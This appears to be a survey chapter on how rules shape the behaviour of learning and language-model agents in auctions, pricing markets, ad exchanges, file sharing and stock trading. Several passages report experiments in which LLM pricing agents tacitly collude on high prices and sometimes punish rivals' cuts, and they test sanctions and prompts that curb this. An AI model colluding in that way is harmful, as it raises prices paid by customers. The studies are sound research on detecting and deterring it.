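In games other than auctions, a single agent can protect itself by having no "swap regret", meaning that it could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, showed that this is not enough for several independent agents, such as those of rival sellers facing the owner of an online marketplace. The owner may still gain by changing strategy over time, even if each agent has no swap regret. Collina and colleagues designed a set of algorithms that together prevent this but have to compute an equilibrium in every round. They also proved that no fast method can work for all games unless a standard conjecture about the difficulty of computing equilibria is false.

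*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) points out that in some games, both sides benefit if one of them uses an agent that the other can manipulate. Protecting an agent from manipulation is therefore not always in its owner's interest.

### Choosing how fast an agent learns

Even an owner who reports honestly and faces fixed rules has to decide how quickly the agent should learn. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, studied this choice for two firms whose agents gradually shift from a high price to a low one. The low price is dominant and the agents always end up charging it, but the firms also care about the profits they earn before then.

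In one example, each firm earns 8 if both prices are high and −1 if both are low. If the prices differ, the cheaper firm earns 9 and the other −3. Choosing the low price gains a firm 1 when its rival's price is high and 2 when it is low, so an agent that cuts its price quickly makes its rival's agent do the same. If both agents start with a 90% chance of choosing the high price and one learns at speed 1, the other's firm does best with a speed of about 0.91. For some payoffs and starting points, both firms choose moderate speeds in equilibrium. If choosing the low price gains at least as much against a high price as against a low one, a firm always earns more when its agent learns faster, and there is no equilibrium unless something limits the speed.

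The answer also depends on when the owner starts counting profits. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) simulates programmers who choose settings for Q-learning, a method in which an agent estimates what each action will earn and updates the estimate after each round. The equilibrium settings are very different if the programmers ignore profits made during training. The paper argues that ignoring those profits makes sense only if the agents train together and then stop learning, which the programmers would have to arrange among themselves.

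*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) tests whether programmers would keep to the learning rate that is best for the group. Its agents repeatedly choose routes through a network whose roads get slower as more agents use them. The group does best when every agent has a learning rate of about 0.6, which means that each new result counts for 60% of the updated estimate. But if all the others use 0.6, a programmer does best to choose about 0.01. If a standards committee recommended the best common rate, each programmer would therefore have an incentive to deviate from it.

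## Rules that help or hinder collusion between programs

Two carriers had to make a deal to collude in the telephone auction, but learning programs can reach a similar result without one. Each program tries different prices or bids and favors those that have earned the most. The programs may settle on terms that suit all of them, although they exchange no messages and nobody told them to cooperate. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that competition law targets agreements between people and may not cover such behavior. A rule-maker can still change the rules under which the programs interact.

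### Bidders that settle on low bids

A Q-learning program usually takes the action it estimates will earn the most in the long run, and occasionally tries another at random. After each round, it moves its estimate for the chosen action partway toward the reward plus the discounted value of its best action.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) ran 1,000 simulations in which two such programs bid against each other in a million auctions for items worth $1 to each. The programs could bid from 5 to 95 cents in steps of 5, and their estimates were their only record of past auctions. If the bidders met only once, both bidding 95 cents would be an equilibrium under either first-price or second-price rules. The programs learned to bid 95 cents in second-price auctions, but in first-price auctions the seller ended up with an average of 24 cents.

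Suppose both programs bid 30 cents in a first-price auction for an item worth a dollar to each, and a coin toss breaks ties. Each earns 35 cents per auction on average. One then discovers that a bid of 35 cents always wins and earns 65 cents. The other now loses every time, so it tries other bids until it also reaches 35. Both then earn only 32.5 cents on average, less than they earned at 30, so they tend to drift back to bidding 30.

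In a second-price auction, a program that outbids its rival has no reason to stay close to the rival's bid, because its own bid does not affect what it pays. The next time the two programs bid the same amount, that amount is therefore likely to be higher, and neither has an incentive to return to lower bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested whether the difference could instead be explained by the second-price auction having a dominant strategy. They charged the winner a weighted average of the two bids, which leaves no dominant strategy, and the programs still bid competitively when the rule was close enough to second-price.

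The seller can keep bids from drifting back down by telling programs what they needed to bid to win. A program can then work out what every possible bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. When both programs bid 35 cents, a bid of 30 would have lost and a bid of 40 would have earned 60 cents, so the programs raise their bids. They stop at about 90 cents, where outbidding the rival by 5 cents earns no more than sharing the wins. Google began giving buyers this information when it moved its display-advertising auctions to first-price rules in 2019.

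Banchio and Skrzypacz warned that this could backfire. Their programs used the information only to improve their estimates, but a programmer could build an agent that remembers recent bids and learns to take turns winning. Other rules helped less. A minimum price of 20 cents mostly just cut off the lowest bids. A third bidder made low bids harder to sustain, but these bids returned when the programs gave more weight to future earnings.

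These results depend heavily on the programs. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids depend on the Q-learners' starting estimates, which Banchio and Skrzypacz set very high to encourage exploration. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the auction format barely affected revenue when the bidders used Q-learning. Second-price auctions brought in more with two other learning methods, and first-price auctions brought in more when the programs paced their spending. Kolumbus and Nisan's regret-minimizing agents also paid more in first-price auctions. A seller therefore cannot choose the safer format without knowing which programs will bid, and programmers can replace their programs after the seller has chosen.

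### Steering customers toward cheaper sellers

Programs that set prices can settle on high ones in much the same way. In a 2020 experiment, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had pairs of Q-learning sellers choose among 15 prices. Each program could react to both sellers' last prices. Prices settled well above the competitive level, which is the equilibrium price for sellers who meet only once.

An online marketplace can respond by changing which sellers its customers see. In *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules that steer demand toward sellers who cut their prices. In an earlier version (2020), they called the simpler rule price-directed prominence and added a dynamic extension. Their theoretical results indicate that such rules can greatly benefit customers even if sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude.

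A simplified example shows why it helps to take past behavior into account. Two sellers with costs of $10 both charge $20, and the platform shows each customer only the cheaper seller, choosing at random if they tie. Each seller earns $5 per customer on average. A seller that cuts its price to $19 earns $9, but only until its rival responds. If the rival responds with a lasting price war, a patient seller will prefer to stay at $20.

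Now suppose a seller that gains the display by cutting its price keeps it until it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than $6. A seller that cuts to $16 is safe, because a rival would have to sell below cost to replace it. It earns $6 per customer from then on, which is better than $5 however patient it is. Both sellers have this incentive, so competition for the display should push the price down further.

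In simulations with Q-learning sellers, Johnson and colleagues found that steering could benefit both customers and the platform. But those gains may require rules that depend on past behavior and treat sellers unequally. Simpler rules can fail because the programs learn to rotate demand among themselves and split the profits. Unequal treatment need not violate the symmetry that Zlotkin and Rosenschein wanted from a protocol, as long as any seller can earn the advantage by cutting its price.

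### Punishment or unfinished learning

Human cartels hold together because members expect to be worse off if they cheat. Calvano and colleagues tested their programs for the same deterrent by forcing one trained seller to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price. The researchers interpreted this as a learned system of reward and punishment.

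Critics argue that pricing programs that appear to collude may never have discovered which price cuts would be profitable. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learning sellers that explore enough do not collude, and there is little evidence that real sellers widely use Q-learning to set prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the punishment theory on 1,024 pairs of trained sellers. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.67. The earlier pattern appeared in nearly all of them, and cutting the price for a single period lost money in 92%. But most rivals also cut their prices after the researchers forced a seller to raise its price, which is hard to explain as punishment for cheating.

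Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then stopped the learning and calculated each seller's best plan against its rival's fixed program. On average, that plan earned 17.5% more than the seller's own program. The gain was still 10.4% in five pairs that they trained until the sellers' programs stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues had done. When they matched sellers from different pairs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, so the sellers had not learned a strategy that worked against sellers they had not trained with.

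Defenders of the collusion reading have responded to its critics. Tran and Yu conclude that Q-learning sellers punish price cuts, because the sellers responded to a rival's cut with one 1.3 times as large and the rival's cut lost money. But they tested only cuts that lasted one period, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found to be unprofitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can lock in high prices and calculates a minimum probability that they will. Some of the strategies it analyzes involve reward and punishment. However, the proof assumes limited experimentation, which is what the critics object to.

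*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that deploying an algorithm is a commitment, and that this commitment can keep prices high even without threats or poor learning. The previous section described a similar effect, in which an owner's misreport committed an agent to behavior that its rival then adapted to.

For Calvano's market, the critics have the better evidence. Customers pay the high price under either explanation, but the explanation affects which rules will help. If programs keep prices high because they have not learned what other prices would earn, publishing more information should lower prices, as it did in the auctions. If they are enforcing a cartel, the same information makes cheating easier to detect. Bringing in new sellers could disrupt pairs of programs trained only against each other, although perhaps not for long. When Calvano and colleagues matched programs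 from different pairs and let them continue learning, the programs recovered part of their lost profit after tens of thousands of periods.

### Sellers run by language models

Language models can set prices without this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market based on Calvano's for 300 periods. Each agent saw the two agents' prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The agents' instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

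Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. In the first, they told the agents not to take actions that undermine profitability, and in the second, they mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. When they replaced some agents' plans with text about avoiding price wars, those agents charged more. Prices were also high in later versions of the experiment with GPT-5.2.

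Tran and Yu doubt that prompted pricing agents usually punish a rival for cutting its price. They made two copies of a running market, forced one seller in one copy to cut its price, and compared the rival's behavior in the two. Of the nine agents they tested, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. Others often wrote about price wars but never started one. GPT-5.2 matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximizing its current profit would have matched about 37% of it. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

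Tran and Yu also trained small models against either a rival that copied the model's last price or one that repeatedly undercut it. When each trained model faced a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. The models trained against the copying rival ignored a 10% price cut, while those trained against the undercutting rival matched it. Training against the undercutting rival produced an enforced cartel in only four of nine runs. A rule-maker watching only prices and profits could not have distinguished the two pairs.

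### Instructions and enforced sanctions

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared this with published sanctions in a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. Two firms made two products, and each could make a different product more cheaply than the other. They could collude by dividing the market, each making mostly one product.

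In the first condition, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts banned collusion and market division. The third used a "governance graph", a public file fixed before each run that listed the possible states of a firm (active, warned, fined or suspended) and the conditions for moving between them. Ordinary software monitored the quantities, without relying on a language model's judgment. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%. Firms that stopped dividing the market could work their way back to good standing.

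Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wanted the expected sanction to be at least as large as the gain from colluding. They based their market on an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, whose figures give each firm a profit of about $1,444 per round in competitive equilibrium and $1,800 if each firm takes one product. A fine of 35% of the $1,800 would cancel the gain of roughly $356 if firms paid it in about 56% of rounds. A 75% fine would cancel it if they paid in about 26% of rounds.

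The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model and three mixed pairs. They scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms' specialization and dominance of a product exceeded the competitive level.

| | No rule | Written ban | Published sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
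| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The sanctions lowered the average score by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rule and by 1.21 compared with the ban. They lowered it in all six pairings, while the ban had no consistent effect and was followed by more collusion between GPT-5 Mini agents. The threat of sanctions alone was seldom enough, as the software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines.

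The size of the improvement is harder to interpret than it appears from the table. The software penalized specialization and market concentration, the same two things the collusion score measured, so firms could have improved their scores by spreading production across both products without competing much harder. Profits fell by 16%, but part of that drop was the fines. Firms under sanctions also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover, so they had more guidance than firms that saw only the ban.

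Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a penalty that was not made public. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices under the two prompts from Fish and colleagues' experiment, with seven runs for each combination of prompt and remedy. Under the prompt that encouraged higher prices, the average index, on the same scale from competitive to monopoly price, was 0.57 without any remedy. A warning that the market was monitored lowered it to 0.24, but six of the seven runs stayed above the competitive price. A penalty that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge lowered the index to 0.08.

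The agents saw only their profits after the penalty, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had noticed a regulator. They apparently responded to lower earnings, as a Q-learning program would. Such a penalty would be harder to set in practice, because Garra's formula uses the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which a real authority would have to estimate. Adding a third seller with random prices had the largest effect and pushed the agents below the new competitive price, but a regulator cannot easily create another seller.

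Simply asking agents to avoid tacit collusion sometimes works, as it did with GPT-5-mini agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). Oversight also reduced collusion among language-model sellers in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), although urgency could keep their prices coordinated even under oversight.

But an instruction is part of an agent's private program, so the rule-maker depends on each programmer to include it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* acknowledges that firms may have no incentive to do so and that an authority may be unable to check. Enforced sanctions avoid this problem because they depend on what agents do in the market, regardless of their prompts.

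## What programmers did when real rules changed

Researchers chose both the rules and the programs in the pricing experiments, but in real markets rival firms write the programs, and much else can change at the same time as the rules. Internet advertising has an unusually full record of how programmers respond to new rules, because its sellers have changed their auction rules more than once.

### Bidding robots in search advertising

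Search engines auction the advertising links that appear with their results. In 1997, a company later called Overture began selling these links by keyword. The highest bidder got the top link, the next highest got the link below it, and each advertiser paid its own bid for each click. Advertisers could change their bids at any time, and some used software to do it.

*Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) explains why the bids never settled. Suppose a click is worth 60 cents to one advertiser and 80 cents to another, and the minimum bid is 5 cents. When the first advertiser bids 60 cents, the second bids 61 and takes the top link. The first cannot profitably bid more, so it drops to 5 cents and keeps the lower link. The second then cuts its bid to 6 cents. They outbid each other a cent at a time until the second reaches 61 cents and the cycle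 restarts.

Overture offered a robot that adjusted an advertiser's bids automatically. The advertiser entered the most it would pay for a click, and the robot raised the bid in one-cent steps to reach the best position within that limit. It also cut the bid whenever a lower one would keep the same position. When two advertisers used such robots, their bids climbed slowly and then collapsed, forming a sawtooth pattern. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern for most keywords, most of the time, in bids from June 2002 to June 2003.

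The payment rule was clearly part of the cause. The robots cut their bids to save money, and a lower bid for the same position saves money only if advertisers pay what they bid.

The advertiser that valued the top link most had it only about half the time. The effect on Overture's revenue is less certain. With a single link for sale, the two advertisers in the example would pay an average of about 33 cents a click over a cycle, compared with 60 cents if they bid honestly in a second-price auction. To estimate the loss in real auctions, Edelman and Ostrovsky treated each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its true value and calculated what VCG payments would have raised for 1,000 keywords. Under VCG, revenue would have been about 7% higher for keywords that averaged at least ten bidders, but about a third lower across all keywords. Both estimates may be too low, since an advertiser can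 value a click at more than its highest bid.

### Paying the next bid down

Google used a different rule when it introduced its own pay-per-click auctions in February 2002. Each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one position below. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2005), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second Price Auction*, named this the generalized second-price auction, or GSP. Overture adopted it too, and was using it by 2004, according to Borgers, Cox and colleagues, in *Equilibrium bids in sponsored search auctions*. (Google also adjusted bids for how often users were likely to click each ad, which the examples here leave out.)

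When only one link is for sale, GSP is an ordinary second-price auction and honest bidding is a dominant strategy, but this isn't true with several links. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The top link gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 199. If the other two bid honestly, the first advertiser gains $1,200 an hour by bidding $10 and winning the top link at $4 a click, but $1,592 by bidding between $2 and $4 and winning the second link at $2 a click.

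| First advertiser's bid | Position | Gain under GSP | Gain under VCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | top | $1,200 | $1,598 |
| $3 | second | $1,592 | $1,592 |

Under GSP, the top link gets 200 clicks an hour at $4 each and the second gets 199 at $2 each, so the advertiser does better to underbid and take the second link. VCG would charge it $402 an hour for the top link instead of $800, which is the value the other advertisers lose: one click worth $4 and 199 clicks worth $2 each. If the second link got only 100 clicks, honest bidding would be best under GSP as well. A programmer writing a GSP bidding agent therefore has to know how many clicks each link attracts and what rivals are bidding.

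GSP can still produce the same payments as VCG. Edelman and colleagues analyzed a version in which all bids rise together from zero and each advertiser drops out when it would gain nothing by continuing. In the example, the third advertiser would drop out at $2 and the second at $2.01, where it would gain the same $398 an hour from either link. The first would then pay $2.01 for each of 200 clicks, or $402, as under VCG. Edelman and colleagues suggested that search engines kept GSP partly because VCG is hard to explain to advertisers. VCG also brings in less revenue from the same bids, and advertisers might be slow to stop underbidding after a switch.

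Robots kept competing under the new rule. In March and April 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten keywords on Google and Yahoo! about every seven minutes. On both, the median time before a different advertiser took the top position was 14 minutes. For "mesothelioma" on Yahoo!, two websites alternated in the top position every 7 to 21 minutes for hours. But for "car rent", one company kept the top link on Yahoo! for the whole period of almost two weeks.

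The value of a click probably did not change every few minutes, so Edelman and Ostrovsky concluded that advertisers were probably still reacting to one another. But they had only rankings for 2005, so they could not tell whether the bids still followed a sawtooth. They also had no keywords still under the old rule to use as a comparison. Their data are therefore more useful for explaining behavior under Overture's first-price rule than for measuring the effect of replacing it.

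### Display ads return to first-price auctions

Display ads, which appear on other websites, went in the opposite direction. Publishers traditionally used second-price auctions, but the highest bid was sometimes far above the second-highest, and publishers wanted more of the difference. Some began using software to adjust minimum prices in real time. Advertisers suspected that publishers were setting these minimums after seeing the bids, which would have the same effect as the fake bid in the telephone auction. A first-price auction removes this suspicion because bidders know what they will pay if they win. Google announced its own switch to first-price auctions in March 2019.

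In *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2021), Goke, Weintraub and colleagues studied four auction format switches on the ad exchange Xandr. Each time, they compared the publishers that switched with others that had not yet switched. Each price increase below is the rise from the average price in the month before the switch to the price on the day after it.

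| Date of switch | Publishers | Price increase | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160 | 73% | still higher after 60 days |
| September 2019 | 44 | 34% | faded within about 60 days |
| April 2020 | 15 | 41% | faded within about 30 days |
| June 2020 | 1 | 63% | faded within about 30 days |

If every program had adjusted its bids correctly at once, prices would have moved straight to a new level and stayed there. Goke and colleagues think that some programs kept bidding close to their advertisers' true values, which is right in a second-price auction but too high under the new rule, and lowered their bids only gradually. The bidding companies probably knew about the new rule, because publishers had told them and every request for bids stated the type of auction. After three of the four switches, prices rose less for advertisers that used the exchange's own bidding program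 than for the rest, which suggests that some programmers adapted better than others.

The comparison groups make this stronger causal evidence than the search data, but the effects of the later switches are less certain than the table suggests. A second statistical method, which gives more weight to publishers with similar earlier prices, showed no significant jump in June 2020 and a less consistent pattern for the two switches before it. The April 2020 increase also reappeared for a time after two months.

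Revenue sometimes fell even when prices rose. The publishers that switched in September 2019 sold 43% fewer ads per day in the following month, and their daily revenue fell by 31%. Goke and colleagues had no data on unsold ads, so they could not test whether the two formats earn the same revenue once unsold space is included. A publisher that looked only at the first few weeks of prices could easily have overestimated the benefit of switching.

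### The rush for parts in a trading tournament

A tournament lets organizers change the rules and watch independent programmers respond. The Trading Agent Competition added a supply chain game in 2003. Six programs compete to earn the most by buying parts from suppliers and manufacturing computers in a simulated economy (McMillen, 2003).

The suppliers' pricing rule made early orders attractive. *Deep Maize Procurement in TAC/SCM* gives the price of a part for delivery in *i* days as

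*p* = *b* − 0.5*b* × *κ*/(500*i*)

where *b* is the base price, *κ* is the number of units the supplier expects to have free by then, and 500*i* is the number it could normally make. Suppose the base price is $1,000 and delivery is in ten days. If nobody has ordered anything, all 5,000 units are free and each costs $500. Once orders have taken up 4,000 of them, the price is $900. A program that placed large orders on the first day could therefore buy at close to half price and leave its rivals with the expensive remainder, though it also had to commit itself before seeing much of the demand for computers.

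Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues report in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament* that early results suggested the teams were heading for an equilibrium in which aggressive buying made the game unprofitable for all of them. They responded by giving their program, Deep Maize, a preemptive strategy meant to block rivals' large early purchases. *Strategic Interactions in a Supply Chain Game* reports that this raised profits for Deep Maize and for the field as a whole. The rules had not changed. The improvement came from one team's program making the rush less rewarding for the others, so it depended on that team taking part.

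The organizers then tried to deter the rush by changing several rules, but the teams continued to buy heavily at the start. In *Empirical mechanism design*, Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006) investigated whether different settings would have worked. Their method uses data to estimate how changing a number in the rules, such as a fee or a limit, affects the outcome once programmers choose new strategies in response. A rule-maker can then search for the value that gives the best outcome.

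Vorobeychik and colleagues found that the estimates matched what the teams had done in the setting they examined, and concluded that probably no reasonable value would have stopped the rush. A real tournament could not have established this, because the organizers see only the values they try, and different teams may enter each year. A modest adjustment might fail because of the pricing formula. A supplier with no orders charges half as much as one with no spare capacity, so a deterrent has to outweigh that discount.

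### A selfish program for sharing files

The opposite happened with BitTorrent, where one new program threatened a system that had been working well. BitTorrent is a public protocol for distributing large files. Users download pieces of a file from one another, and anybody can write a program that takes part. The standard program uses a tit-for-tat strategy, favoring users who upload to it.

In January 2007, computer scientists at the University of Washington released BitTyrant, which follows the same protocol but chooses its partners and upload speeds to benefit its own user. They had noticed that users of the standard program gave away capacity that did nothing to speed up their own downloads. For example, a program might upload 25 kilobytes a second to each of four partners when 10 would have kept them uploading in return. It could instead give each partner 10 and use the remaining 60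 to attract six more.

On real networks, a BitTyrant user with an upload capacity of one megabit a second had a median performance gain of 70%. The University of Washington researchers found that individual users benefited whether or not others had switched. But if everybody used it selfishly, average performance could fall, because the system had relied on capacity that users gave away. Users of the standard program could also do worse as generous users disappeared. This resembles the incentive to install defective software in the internet game.

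Researchers disagree about the reason for the gain. In *Unveiling BitTyrant*, Carra, Michiardi and Neglia attributed it to the larger number of connections BitTyrant opens, rather than to how it divides its upload capacity among them. A programmer might therefore have gained the advantage just by having the client open more connections, which is a much simpler change. They also found BitTyrant's behavior surprisingly altruistic. When most users run it, the individual advantage disappears and the network becomes much less efficient.

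The protocol stayed the same while the program changed, so the measured gain is good evidence that the rules rewarded departing from the standard strategy. Software developers later suggested minor repairs to the protocol. *RatFish*, a proposal for a protocol that would give users no reason to cheat, argues that these repairs left the main weaknesses in place and that BitTorrent still gave better service to cheating programs.

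### Racing to the stock exchange

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2013) that this rule, called continuous trading, makes firms spend money on being slightly faster than one another.

Suppose a trading firm offers shares at $100.01, and public news raises their value to $100.10. Ten equally fast firms, including the seller, see the news. The seller sends a message to withdraw its offer, and the other nine send orders to buy. Chance determines which message the exchange processes first, so nine times out of ten the seller loses 9 cents a share. To cover these losses, it has to offer all its customers worse prices. A firm can improve its odds by buying a faster connection, but if all ten buy one, the odds return to what they were and each firm has paid for the equipment.

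Such opportunities arise constantly because the prices of related securities do not adjust at the same moment. The prices move together over periods that people notice, but the correlation breaks down over very short intervals. A program that sees one price move can therefore trade the other security before its price adjusts. Budish adds in his slides, *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, that the arms race has not eliminated these profits.

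Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as 10 or 100 milliseconds, and then carry out all possible trades at a single price, so being a few microseconds faster would rarely matter. In the example, the seller would usually have time to withdraw its offer. If it didn't, the nine buyers would have to compete on price, pushing it up toward $100.10.

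Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill later measured the races using messages from the London Stock Exchange, including failed orders, which ordinary trading data leave out. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) gives their main results for large companies in the FTSE 100. Races accounted for about 20% of trading volume and cost roughly half a basis point, or 50 pence for every £10,000 traded. That cost was about a third of the effective spread, a standard measure of what investors pay to trade immediately.

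These figures show that programmers respond to the reward for speed, but not what would happen without it. The closest test is in Taiwan, which made the reverse change on March 23, 2020, when its stock exchange switched from matching orders in auctions every five seconds to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 of the exchange's largest stocks with stocks in South Korea, which had responded to the pandemic in a similar way.

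As the theory predicts, firms offering to trade lost more to better-informed or faster traders after the switch. Their other costs and profits fell, but by less, so trading became more expensive overall. The increase was mostly in the stocks that traded most often. Among the least traded stocks in the sample, the two effects canceled out. Trading volume rose, and Indriawan and colleagues thought the races themselves were probably the reason.

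Other evidence from Taiwan favors continuous trading. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Yi-Tsung Lee, Roberto Riccò and Kai Wang found that small and medium-sized companies' stocks became easier to trade after the switch, and their prices became more efficient. Large companies' stock prices became only marginally more efficient. Faster traders gained the most, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more than before. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) credits continuous trading with narrower spreads and better prices generally. But Citadel Securities is a major trading firm with a stake in the outcome, and Indriawan and colleagues' finding about the busiest stocks is evidence against such a broad claim.

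The two academic studies conflict less than they first appear to, because their differing results mostly concern different stocks. Batch auctions may suit heavily traded stocks, where races are common, better than thinly traded ones. But the comparison with Korea cannot remove every effect of the pandemic. Taipei Times (2020) reported on the day of the switch that a two-week sell-off had erased $340 billion of market value. Taiwan's five-second interval was also at least 50 times as long as the ones Budish suggested, so much faster auctions may not have the same problems.

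If the interval between auctions is too long, prices lag behind the news because no new price can form until the next auction. If it is too short, part of the race returns. Researchers also disagree about whether batch auctions make prices more stable. Jagannathan found that auctions a minute apart would make crashes in stock prices much less severe, while *Frequent batch auction versus continuous time auction under order cancellation* (2025) concludes from a model that batch auctions make trading easier but worsen volatility.

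European traders adopted batch auctions partly in response to a cap on "dark" trading, in which orders stay hidden until they trade. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) reports that batch auctions grew rapidly after the cap took effect in January 2018, and that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) opened an inquiry that November because it was concerned that traders were using them to get around the cap. ESMA found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions took their prices from other markets. About 80% traded at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices on the continuous exchanges.

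These auctions therefore did little to set prices, though they may still have protected traders. *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* (Zhang and Ibikunle, 2021) links the auctions to smaller losses for traders facing better-informed counterparties. The cap on dark trading harmed liquidity more than the auctions could offset.

Exchanges have their own reasons to keep continuous trading. They sell fast connections and collect fees on the extra trades that races create. In 2021, the exchange operator Cboe got permission to hold batch auctions on one of its smaller American exchanges, but it planned to keep continuous trading there too, so firms would still have a reason to write faster programs.

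## Language-model agents under the same rules

Overture's bidding robot and the programs in the trading tournament each followed a strategy that a programmer had written for that market. The programmer of a language-model agent usually doesn't write a strategy, but chooses a general-purpose model, often one that another company trained, and adds a prompt that describes the rules and what the owner wants. The model then works out a plan each time it acts.

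Proofs that honest bidding is a dominant strategy still hold for language-model agents, because they depend on payoffs and not on how a bidder reasons. But Zlotkin and Rosenschein relied on programmers to read such a proof and write honest programs. A model that makes its own plan has to infer from the text of the rules that honest bidding is its best strategy. Some models do this perfectly and others do not, and the same model can succeed or fail depending on the wording.

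### When honesty is obviously best

Sealed second-price auctions are strategy-proof, meaning that honesty is a dominant strategy, but people often bid wrongly in them. In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard called obvious strategy-proofness. It requires that, wherever an agent could first depart from honest play, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

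The sealed auction fails this test. Suppose an item is worth $30 to a bidder. If it bids $30, the worst outcome is that it gains nothing. If it bids $25, the best outcome is that nobody else bids and it gets the item free, a gain of $30. Bidding $25 is never better, but to see this the bidder has to compare the two bids against the same rival bids, one case at a time.

An ascending auction passes the test. The price rises in small steps, and at each step a bidder either stays or leaves for good. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. If a bidder values the item at $30, leaving at $20 is certain to gain them nothing, while planning to stay until $30 gains them nothing at worst. Staying above $30 can never bring a gain. If everyone is honest, the same bidder wins at the same price as in the sealed auction.

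In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran both auctions with three bidders, whose values ranged from $0 to $49. They chose four older models that make enough mistakes to show whether a change helps. The table gives the average difference between an agent's bid or exit price and its value.

| Model | Sealed auction | Ascending auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
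| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The models bid too little, whereas people in such experiments tend to bid too much. The models' most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense if winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of the item's value on average, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. A rule-maker who switched between these rules would therefore have had little influence on GPT-4o's bids, even though the best strategy is different under each rule.

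### A sentence in the prompt

A rule-maker who cannot change an auction's format can still explain it better. Zhu and colleagues kept the sealed auction and added various texts to the prompt. The errors below are the average absolute difference between bid and value.

| Added text | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Describes what happens if the bid wins and if it loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
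| States that the bid decides whether the agent wins, not what it pays | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Asks for the worst case of each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tells the agent to avoid risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The first two texts helped all four models, but the evidence falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance after correcting for the twenty texts the researchers tried. Asking agents to think about other bidders did harm because it encouraged them to guess about rivals.

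Each agent wrote a short plan before bidding. Bids improved after the sentence about winning and paying, but none of the 600 plans that followed it repeated its point. Asking for the worst case filled the plans with talk of worst cases, but the bids stayed much the same. A programmer who wants to know whether an agent has understood the rules therefore has to look at its bids.

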